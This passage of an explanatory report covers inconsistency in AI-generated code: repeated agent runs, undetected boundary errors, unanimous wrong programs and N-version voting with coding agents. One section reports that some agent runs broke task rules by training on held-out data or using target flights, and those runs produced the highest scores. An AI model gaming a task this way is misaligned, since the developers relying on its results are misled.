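The last row is the second minus the third. It also limits how often the result changes between two runs. Five runs with mixed results must split four to one or three to two. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, four differ in a four-to-one split and six differ in a three-to-two split. The share of tasks whose result changes between two runs must therefore be 0.4 to 0.6 times the last row, which is 15% to 22% for DeepSWE-preview and 11% to 16% for Devstral-2.

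These changes hardly affect the overall scores. For Devstral-2, between 54 and 81 of the 500 tasks changed result from one run to another, but the standard deviation of its score was only 1.1 percentage points. Newly failed tasks offset most of the newly solved ones. Across all twelve set-ups, the best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable. When DeepSWE-preview ran with nano-agent, the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both temperature 1 and temperature 0, but the average share of solved tasks fell by about a third, from 31.4% to 20.4%, at the lower temperature.

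### How early two runs separate

Bjarnason and colleagues compared the runs token by token and found that two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. An early difference in wording can lead to a different repair, because a different search term returns different files, and the agent reads those files before choosing its next step.

At first, though, the agents' broad approach stays much the same. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a sequence of stages, such as finding the fault, reproducing it, editing the code and checking the repair. At temperature zero, they compared ordinary runs with monitored runs up to the monitor's first intervention. The similarity was often 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical sequences.

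When models repeat a task, the number of steps they take varies more for some than for others. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks at temperature 0.5. The standard deviation in the number of steps, as a share of the average, was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures don't measure whether the repairs agree, because two runs can make the same repair in very different numbers of steps, or contradictory repairs in the same number.

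### Fifty-two identical runs on one task

Pass-or-fail results change less often as agents approach a perfect score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) includes in its review of earlier work HarnessTax, a 2026 study that gave each agent three attempts at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The best agent in that study succeeded in 88 of its 90 attempts (97.8%), so its result can have changed between attempts on at most two tasks. But an agent can pass the same tests every time and still deliver work of varying quality.

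Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured that quality on a single task in September 2026. An agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and must improve its predictions. The researchers then test the delivered program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one.

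One experiment combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two openly available models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same instructions, data and computing budget. The original program scored 0.7148. Counting only runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings averaged between 0.7361 and 0.7456, and individual runs improved on the original by 0.0007 to 0.0547. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average, roughly half to two thirds of a pairing's average improvement.

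Almost all of this variation came from the agents' work. When the researchers retrained a delivered program from scratch, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002. But they couldn't hold the hosted models completely fixed, because a provider can change the software or the load on its servers at any time.

The task is inexact and accepts any program that predicts better, so the differences in score aren't contradictions. But they make it hard to choose an agent from a few trials. The six averages were only 0.0095 apart, less than the typical difference between two runs of one pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible comparisons.

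Runs also differed in whether they followed the rules. The instructions allowed the agent to train its program on one file and check it on another, but five of the 312 runs trained on both. Another five broke a different rule by computing statistics from the flights they were supposed to predict. Five of the 52 runs that combined Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke a rule, so a developer who ran this pairing once would have had about a one in ten chance of getting a program that did so. A high score would not have shown that the program followed the rules, because the seven highest scores in the experiment all came from runs that broke one.

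Outputs still varied with a larger model. The researchers ran the same three agents 52 times each with GLM-5.3. It scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, but four of its 156 runs delivered programs that failed during scoring, and two returned the original program unchanged.

### Whether the same vulnerabilities come back

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, such as code that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Ordinary tests often miss such faults, so two programs can give the same results while only one of them is safe. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore (2023)* reports that three of the seven programs counted for one problem in the language C, all written by an early version of ChatGPT, were vulnerable. A developer who received one of the four safe programs would have had no reason to suspect that the same request could produce an unsafe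 one.

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) studied repetition on a larger scale. Three openly available models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, wrote three C++ programs each for each of 851 contest problems at temperature 1. The researchers ran the programs with sanitizers, which report memory errors and similar faults as they happen. The sanitizers found a fault in 8.6% to 9.8% of the programs that compiled, depending on the model, and in 2.6% of human-written programs. Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three rounds.

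Mahmud and colleagues reasonably take this stability as evidence that the gap between models and people isn't an accident of sampling. But a stable rate doesn't show whether a second request would produce the same fault. A model with a steady rate of 10% might write unsafe code for the same tenth of the tasks in every round, in which case asking again would never help. If it wrote unsafe code for a different, random tenth each time, about 27% of tasks would get at least one unsafe program in three rounds, and comparing the programs could reveal most of the faults.

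The rate also depends on the tool. Mahmud and colleagues checked the same programs with ESBMC, which searches for faults mathematically, including in parts of a program the tests never reach. Of the 4,962 programs both tools examined, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were on both lists. Two security checks can therefore disagree about most of the programs they flag, even when the code hasn't changed.

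## Why a developer who sees one output misses the contradiction, and what that risks

A contradiction is between two programs, so a developer who has only one can't see it. If the shop's owner receives the program with `>`, they can't tell whether the model writes `>` every time, in 70% of samples or in 10%, because the program looks the same in all three cases.

The owner could still find the gap by reading the specification, because "The threshold is 100" doesn't specify how to treat an order of exactly 100. But without seeing a second program that uses `>=`, the owner would have to think of that case unprompted.

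Coding tools usually show one output at a time. According to GitHub's documentation, its assistant Copilot shows the developer one suggestion. To see another, the developer has to hover over the first and click an arrow, press a keyboard shortcut or open several suggestions in a new tab. Someone who likes the first suggestion has no reason to look for others. Yet in an analysis of 17,048 Copilot solutions to 2,025 exercises from the practice site LeetCode, the first solution was less likely to be correct than later ones.

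### Why each version looks right

A reviewer who reads one program looks for signs of a mistake, such as a function that doesn't exist, a missing step or a conflict with the request. Neither discount program shows any of these signs, and a shop might sensibly use either rule.

The model's explanation doesn't help, because it describes the version the developer received. If the opening comment reads "more than 100", the code will almost certainly use `>`, and the closing summary will probably read "more than 100" too. All three reflect the same decision, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal that the specification can be read another way.

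Explanations also make people less inclined to ask again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictitious model called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. When Theta cited no sources, an explanation had these effects:

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
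|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Had a follow-up question after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. A developer may know more about a program's purpose than the participants knew about the water content of lungs and skin, so the figures may not apply to code. The fall in follow-up questions is still a concern, since a developer who is satisfied with the first output won't request a second.

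Programmers report the same temptation. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who merged a change after a quick skim because the model's explanation was confident and included a tidy summary of edge cases. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. A summary that mentioned an order of exactly 100 could help, but only if the developer stopped to ask whether the price was right.

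Longer code makes the decisive line harder to spot. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. In a real shop's code, the discount comparison might be one line among several hundred.

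Knowing that a model wrote the code doesn't reliably make people more careful. Singh and colleagues labelled some changes as written by a person and others as written by AI, and found no statistically supported effect on acceptance. But Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students, some of whom learned that the code they were repairing came from a language model. Those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. In a third experiment, participants who used an AI assistant for security-related programming wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure.

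### How often tests miss the difference

Running the program gives the developer another chance to notice the problem. If a share *q* of inputs exposes it and the developer picks *n* inputs at random, the chance that every test misses it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose again that 2% of the shop's orders come to exactly 100. The probability that twenty tests based on random orders all miss that case is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

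Rarer faults go undetected through much more testing. The missile-launch program described in the next section failed on 419 of a million inputs, and the chance that such a program passes 200 random tests is 0.999581²⁰⁰, or about 92%. The table also includes a third case, in which the tester picks totals at random from the 20,001 possible ones, regardless of how often customers spend each amount.

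| Inputs that expose the problem | Missed by 20 tests | Missed by 200 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 2% | almost never | 149 |
| 419 in a million | 99% | 92% | 66% | about 7,150 |
| 1 in 20,001 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | about 59,900 |

In the last row, random testing needs more tests than there are possible totals, because random picks repeat. Trying every total once would be quicker.

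Problems that testing misses can appear soon after release, because customers run the program far more often than testers do. A shop with 1,000 orders a day would apply the disputed rule about 20 times on the first day. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs would fail about once every 2,400 runs.

Developers seldom choose test inputs at random, so these figures are only a guide. A trained tester would try 100 early because it is the threshold in the specification. Someone clicking through a demonstration of the shop is more likely to enter ordinary amounts such as 80 and 150.

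Even when a test uses an order of exactly 100, the developer must also know that the price is wrong or at least question it, because the program with `>` charges 100 without crashing or showing a warning. If the developer would question the price half the time, 20 random tests reveal the mistake only about 17% of the time (33% × 50%). Tests that a model writes from the program's own code are even worse, because the model tends to use the program's current output as the expected result.

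A developer with two programs can notice that one returns 90 and the other 100 without knowing which is right. But this only happens if the programs use different rules and the tests include an order of 100. If the model writes `>` in 70% of samples and the other rule in the rest, two programs use different rules 42% of the time. Twenty random tests include an order of 100 about 33% of the time, so two programs and 20 tests reveal the contradiction only about 14% of the time. Testing the boundary of 100 on purpose raises this to 42%, and doing so with ten programs raises it to 97%.

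### What developers say about their checks

Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh about how they use AI coding tools. About three quarters were software engineers, and 80% used the tools several times a day or more. When asked how they check generated code before running it, 25% said they thoroughly read every line, 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

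The most common check was to run the code and look at the output, which 73.3% did, while 66.4% traced the logic in their heads. Only 26.7% used unit tests (small automatic tests of individual functions), and 20.7% had a colleague review the code. Looking at the output is a good way to catch a crash or an absurd price, but it often misses a reasonable price that follows the wrong rule.

All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure includes anyone who had done so even once, and most programmers could probably say the same about code from their colleagues. The survey doesn't report the rate of bugs per program or how many of the bugs came from a question the specification left open.

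Together, the two results suggest that reading the code isn't enough to catch subtle bugs. A quarter of the 116 respondents, or 29 people, read every line, and only one of the 116 had never accepted code with a subtle bug. So at least 28 of the 29 had accepted such code at some point, although some may have become careful readers as a result.

Careful reading still seems to help. Respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). Both measures in each correlation are self-reported, and Latif and colleagues warn that general conscientiousness may explain part of the link. More experienced respondents also read more carefully, but only from eight years of programming experience onward. Half of that group reported reading every line, compared with about one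 in ten of those with up to seven years.

Reviewers say that they're stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For the AI-written ones, 64.9% of respondents had less initial trust and 61.1% required more evidence. The answers also differed in these respects:

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
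|---|---|---|
| Regard their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

A reviewer reasoning through critical cases would find the discount problem if they thought of an order of exactly 100 and then asked what the owner wanted. A reviewer who thinks only of empty baskets and negative totals would approve either program.

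The respondents also said they more often rewrite part of the logic themselves when the change is AI-written and non-trivial. This produces a second version by a different author. If the reviewer writes `>=` and the pull request has `>`, the reviewer can see the contradiction even without having thought about the boundary before.

### What observers saw developers do

People don't always check code the way they say they do, so Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers work. Each spent 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their own AI tools while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. Three read every generated file before running anything. Two checked the application almost entirely through its interface and didn't read the source code.

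Midway through the session, the observers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three couldn't find the relevant code, including the two who hadn't read it. A developer in that position could notice a wrong price on the screen but not a questionable comparison in the code.

These sessions are better evidence of behaviour than the survey is, but the group is too small to estimate how common each habit is. The researchers recruited the participants from their own professional network. The participants also knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

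Cost also affected their choices. One participant had doubts about the code but accepted it because throwing it away would have wasted the tokens already paid for. The participant planned to fix any bugs later. A developer who reasons this way is unlikely to pay for a second program just to compare it with the first.

Records from software projects are also less reassuring than reviewers' own accounts. Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies in which many pull requests from coding agents received no human review. This doesn't prove that the survey respondents overstated their caution, because they had experience of code review, while some of the unreviewed changes may come from projects without a reviewer.

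Faults in generated code reach real projects. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for developers' notes such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They inspected 914 candidate changes by hand to remove false matches, examined 299 conversations with ChatGPT and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They identified 87 types of problem in this material, 50 of which were not in earlier classifications.

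This search could find only problems that someone had noticed and blamed on AI. If the shop used the wrong discount rule for years and nobody complained, no developer would write a note about fixing it. Tufano and colleagues also excluded conversations with only one request and one response, because the developer had no opportunity to report a mistake. A developer who takes the first program and leaves produces this kind of conversation.

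None of these studies counted missed contradictions. To do that, researchers would have to generate several programs for each request, give each developer one, and check whether the developer found the input on which the programs differ.

### Whether it helps to show several outputs

A tool could show the developer two or more programs from the start, but the developer would still have to notice the difference and take it seriously. Most experiments on this question used text instead of code.

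An early exception is *Better Together?* by Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022). They asked 32 software engineers to translate two data structures from Java to Python, with and without help from TransCoder, a translation model. TransCoder's translations were correct only 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the languages and the number of attempts. Some engineers received one translation and others five, and the researchers also varied the quality. Engineers made fewer errors with the translations than when working alone. The number of translations affected how they worked more than the quality did.

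The result is encouraging, but when two translations differed, these engineers could check the original Java program to see what the translation should do. The shop's owner has no such reference. The model is also several generations old, and the main finding about multiple translations concerns the engineers' work process, not whether they noticed more contradictions.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that ranks models by how often programmers choose their code. It shows two completions from different models, one above the other, and the programmer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both. The tool randomizes the order so that a habit of choosing the top one doesn't distort the results. A choice shows which completion the programmer preferred, but the programmer may not have noticed that the two behaved differently. For example, someone could accept the `>` version because it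 had clearer variable names.

An experiment with text is closer to the shop's situation because the contradiction was between separate outputs. The 252 participants read one, two or three passages, supposedly from an AI assistant, about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Participants whose passages contradicted each other rated the assistant's ability lower and scored higher on questions about the content. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three, so adding more outputs doesn't necessarily help a reader.

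In contrast, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, found no significant effect on trust. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all of them university students, answered one question three times: with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with another ten in which colours marked similar passages. The order varied from person to person. None of the study's four questions involved code. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

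The study's interviews are more informative than its trust scores. Some participants treated agreement between answers as proof of accuracy, and one said if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Others trusted the model less when its answers differed, but one participant saw the variety as a sign of the model's extensive knowledge.

One question was a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a set of ten answers to it. Eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest in her family. Two begin with the correct answer, Clarissa. A participant who noticed the disagreement but followed the majority would still have been wrong.

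Two larger experiments found that contradictions change what people do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 604 participants the same kind of factual question that Kim and colleagues had used. Some of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. In one, Theta first said it was possible to dive at a sunken city, then said diving there was completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't.

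Kim and colleagues found a similar effect for wrong answers. Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contained a contradiction. That comparison is less certain, because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by accident. Some of the difference may come from the questions those three explanations covered.

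These findings are compatible with the smaller study, which found no effect on trust. Swoopes and colleagues measured how people felt about the model, while Chen and colleagues measured whether people used its answer. The ten answers in the smaller study also often agreed on the main point, so many participants had no serious contradiction to react to.

But less agreement isn't always better judgement, because half of the self-contradictory responses in Chen and colleagues' experiment gave the right answer, and rejecting those was a mistake. Most participants still followed the answer even when they saw the contradiction.

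In both large experiments, the contradiction was inside a single response. A single discount program contains no such contradiction, so these results show only what might happen once a developer has both versions. They may also overstate the benefit for code. Kim and colleagues note that a contradiction may have little or no effect if the text is long, complex or technical enough to hide it, and most programs are. A tool that ran both programs and displayed "90" and "100" for the same order would make the contradiction as obvious as the one about diving, but none of these experiments tested such a display with programmers.

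### What can go wrong after a developer accepts one output

The most direct risk is that chance, rather than the owner, decides what a shop charges its customers. If 50 shops sent the same request to the model that writes `>` in 70% of samples, about 35 would charge 100 for an order of exactly 100 and about 15 would charge 90. Researchers have documented such variation across repeated runs, including coding agents whose repairs pass the tests in one run and fail in the next. The effect on customers is an inference, but a developer who uses the first output without further checks cannot prevent it.

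The accidental choice can later look deliberate. A new employee who reads `total > 100` will probably assume that someone at the shop decided on that rule, and the person who accepted the code may not be able to correct them. One respondent told Latif and colleagues that they had submitted mostly AI-written code, couldn't explain its structure in the review, and had to go back and relearn it.

A second risk arises when the developer asks for a change. Suppose the owner wants free delivery for orders above 50, and the model rewrites the whole pricing function to add it. The new version might also switch the discount rule from `>` to `>=`. If the model wrote each version independently, the rule would change at least once across five versions 83% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, because the model usually sees the existing function and can copy the comparison. But the owner asked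 about delivery and will probably test only the delivery charge.

The discount rule change is hypothetical, but silent changes do happen. One developer surveyed by Latif and colleagues described an AI-written fix that switched off input validation, the code that rejects unsuitable data. The program still ran, so nothing drew attention to the missing validation.

A model can also contradict itself within one system when it writes the parts in separate requests. The shopping basket might use `>=` while the invoice uses `>`, so a customer sees a price of 90 and is then billed 100. If the requests are independent, two parts would follow different rules 42% of the time, and among three parts, at least two would differ 63% of the time. Each part could still pass its own tests, so a customer might be the first to notice the contradiction.

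The evidence for this risk is indirect. One developer in the observation study described an application whose backend, which runs on the server, and frontend, which runs in the user's browser, no longer followed the same rules for communicating. The application still passed a quick demonstration. However, this developer preferred to write the backend by hand and use AI for the frontend. The case shows that parts of a system can become incompatible unnoticed, but AI may not have generated both parts.

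Another developer described a likely cause of such mismatches. Members of the developer's team had each kept their own instruction files, which the coding agent read automatically, so two colleagues could type the same request and give the model different input. The team later moved to shared instructions to keep its work consistent. These would prevent the pricing mismatch only if they included a rule for an order of exactly 100.

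The last risk is that a team will trust a model because its first program was safe. One safe program is very weak evidence that the next will be safe. If a share *u* of the model's programs is unsafe, the first one is safe with probability 1 − *u*. This probability falls below 5% only when *u* is above 95%, so with 95% confidence, one safe program rules out only unsafe rates above 95%.

Researchers have documented both safe and vulnerable programs for the same request. Suppose one program in ten is unsafe, close to the rate Mahmud and colleagues found with one set of tools. A team that reviews the first program would find it safe nine times in ten. If the team then accepted ten more without review, at least one would be unsafe about 65% of the time, assuming the faults occur independently. The reviewer's approval covers only the program they read, but it is unknown how many teams rely on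 it to accept later ones.

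## When every output agrees and is wrong

If ten programs for the same specification give identical results, the developer knows that the model is consistent, but not that it is right. Suppose the shop's model writes `>` in every sample, but the owner wants the discount to apply to an order of exactly 100. Every program will charge the full 100 for that order, no matter how many the owner requests. The owner finds no contradiction, and may trust the price more than if they had requested a single program.

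### One reading, repeated every time

Richter and Papadakis named this failure detrimental semantic collapse in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. A task has collapsed if all the programs sampled for it fall into one behavioural cluster. The collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is correct and detrimental if it is wrong. Without an oracle, nobody can tell which has happened, because the programs agree in both cases.

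The main example is task 294 of MBPP, which is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. The description doesn't specify how to compare them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, integer or decimal, in every trial, while the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. For a list containing "red", 7 and 9.5, the model's programs would return 9.5, but the correct result under the tests is 7.

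Most people would probably read the task as the model did, since nothing in it suggests ignoring 9.5. The programs are wrong only because the task's author had something else in mind. In other cases the model repeats its own mistake. Wei and colleagues describe three programs by Qwen3-8B that each step backwards through a sequence differently, but all leave the final element out of the count. A reviewer who saw three different programs reach the same total might conclude that it was correct.

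### How often all ten programs are wrong together

Richter and Papadakis counted these cases in the same experiment that measured disagreement rates for flawed descriptions. With ten programs generated per task from the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model. On the three flawed versions of MBPP, it affected 23% to 55% of tasks.

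For GPT-4.1-mini, the paper's figures also show how often unanimous programs were wrong:

| Flawed descriptions | All ten agreed | All ten agreed and were wrong | Share of unanimous tasks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

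On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, agreement among all ten programs was almost no evidence that they were correct. It was much better evidence on HumanEval, whose descriptions include worked examples. The 87% figure for contradictory tasks exaggerates the problem because some of those tasks are almost impossible to pass.

On LiveCodeBench, the flaws in the descriptions made almost no difference. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 32.4% with the original wording and 31.9% with the flawed one. The model often fails these hard problems in the same way every time.

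The rates could be too high if the provider returned stored outputs. The comparison also relied on the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a developer wouldn't have. When the researchers used 1,000 generated inputs instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose by a relative 3% to 14% on most of the flawed benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench it fell by about half.

Coding agents also repeat their mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports results for four models on 50 tasks each. GPT-5 consistently produced a wrong repair on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 on 33. The wrong repairs for each of these tasks resembled each other far more than those for tasks where an agent failed in varying ways. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models were consistently wrong, which suggests that something in the tasks themselves misled them.

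### More samples and higher temperatures

Richter and Papadakis also measured how the number of programs and the temperature affect detrimental collapse. They used GPT-4.1-mini on the original descriptions, at a temperature of 0.8 unless stated otherwise:

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Cost for MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 program | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% | $0.14 |
| 5 programs | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% | $0.72 |
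| 10 programs | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% | $1.44 |
| 25 programs | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% | $3.59 |
| 10 programs, temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% | $1.44 |
| 10 programs, temperature 1 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% | $1.44 |

A single program has nothing to be compared with, so the first row is just the error rate. On MBPP, one program was wrong on 24.1% of tasks, and ten programs were all wrong in the same way on 11.1%. Comparing ten programs therefore gave no warning of nearly half of the errors. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 costs nothing and removed roughly a fifth to a half of the silent failures, but many current models don't let developers change this setting.

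These improvements show only that the model produced a second behaviour, which may also be wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's first program was correct for 36.4% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, and at least one of 25 programs was correct for 48.4%. For more than half of the tasks, all 25 programs were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have found a correct one.

At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, generating ten programs for each of the 378 MBPP tasks cost $13.04. Confidence that the model rarely produces a program that behaves differently would take about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 in total, or about a dollar per task. That might be reasonable for an important function, but 300 matching programs would still not show that they do what the task requires.

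### Separately written programs as a safeguard

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from one specification without communicating. All versions then run on every input, and the system uses the majority result. The idea came from hardware, where a machine can keep working when one of three identical parts fails.

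The benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If each of three programs fails with probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each program fails on one input in 1,000, this probability is about three in a million, so voting would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Some systems used only two programs, which can't produce a majority but can reveal a disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Other engineers proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that every matching result was correct. A developer who compares two samples from a language model makes the same assumption.

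Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a simplified missile-defence program that reads radar points, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone in Pascal, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

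Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave entirely correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repetition. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

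The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison function with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined at that stage all occurred at both universities.

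Avizienis and several former students blamed the result on a casual development process. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led team had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to the critics' own. They also stressed that their result ruled out independence only for this problem and didn't show that voting was useless. The average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the average group of three on 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. If all the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the improvement would have been nearly 500 times.

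One critic also objected that programs can fail on the same input with different wrong results, in which case no wrong result wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a result has failed too. The objection still matters to a developer looking for contradictions, because different wrong results would be visible. But a launch decision is a yes-or-no answer, which can be wrong in only one way, so two programs that both get it wrong will agree.

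### Why programs by different authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input *x*. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input *X* is then

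E[*θ*(*X*)²] = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var(*θ*(*X*)).

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so joint failures are always at least as common as they would be under independence. They are equally common only if every input is equally hard.

In the shop, the variance is much larger than the first term. Suppose 30% of programs use the wrong rule, which affects the 2% of orders that come to exactly 100. The average failure probability is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. If programs failed independently, two would both fail on 0.006² = 0.000036 of orders. But two programs both use the wrong rule with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and they then charge the same wrong price on the same 2% of orders. They therefore both fail on 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018 of orders, which is 50 times as many.

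Littlewood and Miller extended the argument to programs from two different sources, *A* and *B*, such as two models:

E[*θ*_A(*X*) *θ*_B(*X*)] = E[*θ*_A(*X*)] E[*θ*_B(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*_A(*X*), *θ*_B(*X*)).

The covariance is large if the same inputs are hard for both sources. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent programs. A second model is therefore most useful if it tends to fail on different inputs from the first, even if it makes as many mistakes.

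### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

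Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Those totals understate the difference. The worst program failed so often that many of its failures would have coincided with other programs' failures by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. Without it, about 30 cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, but at least 419 would still have been observed.

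Using different programming languages didn't stop programs from failing on the same inputs. In each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Ron and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

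Most of this came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

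A smaller group of failures came from a rule about angles. The specification doesn't settle whether a program should measure the inside angle formed by three points, which is at most 180 degrees, or may measure the angle on the other side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the two methods give different results in very close cases with the limited-precision comparison function. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed on some of these inputs.

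Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle rule error but not the circumcircle error. Whether three points fit inside a circle of radius 6 has only one answer, so the question was clear and the programs used the wrong method to answer it. A better specification could have warned against this mistake, but only if its author already knew about it.

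### How much voting helps

Voting still reduced the failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed on the same input:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
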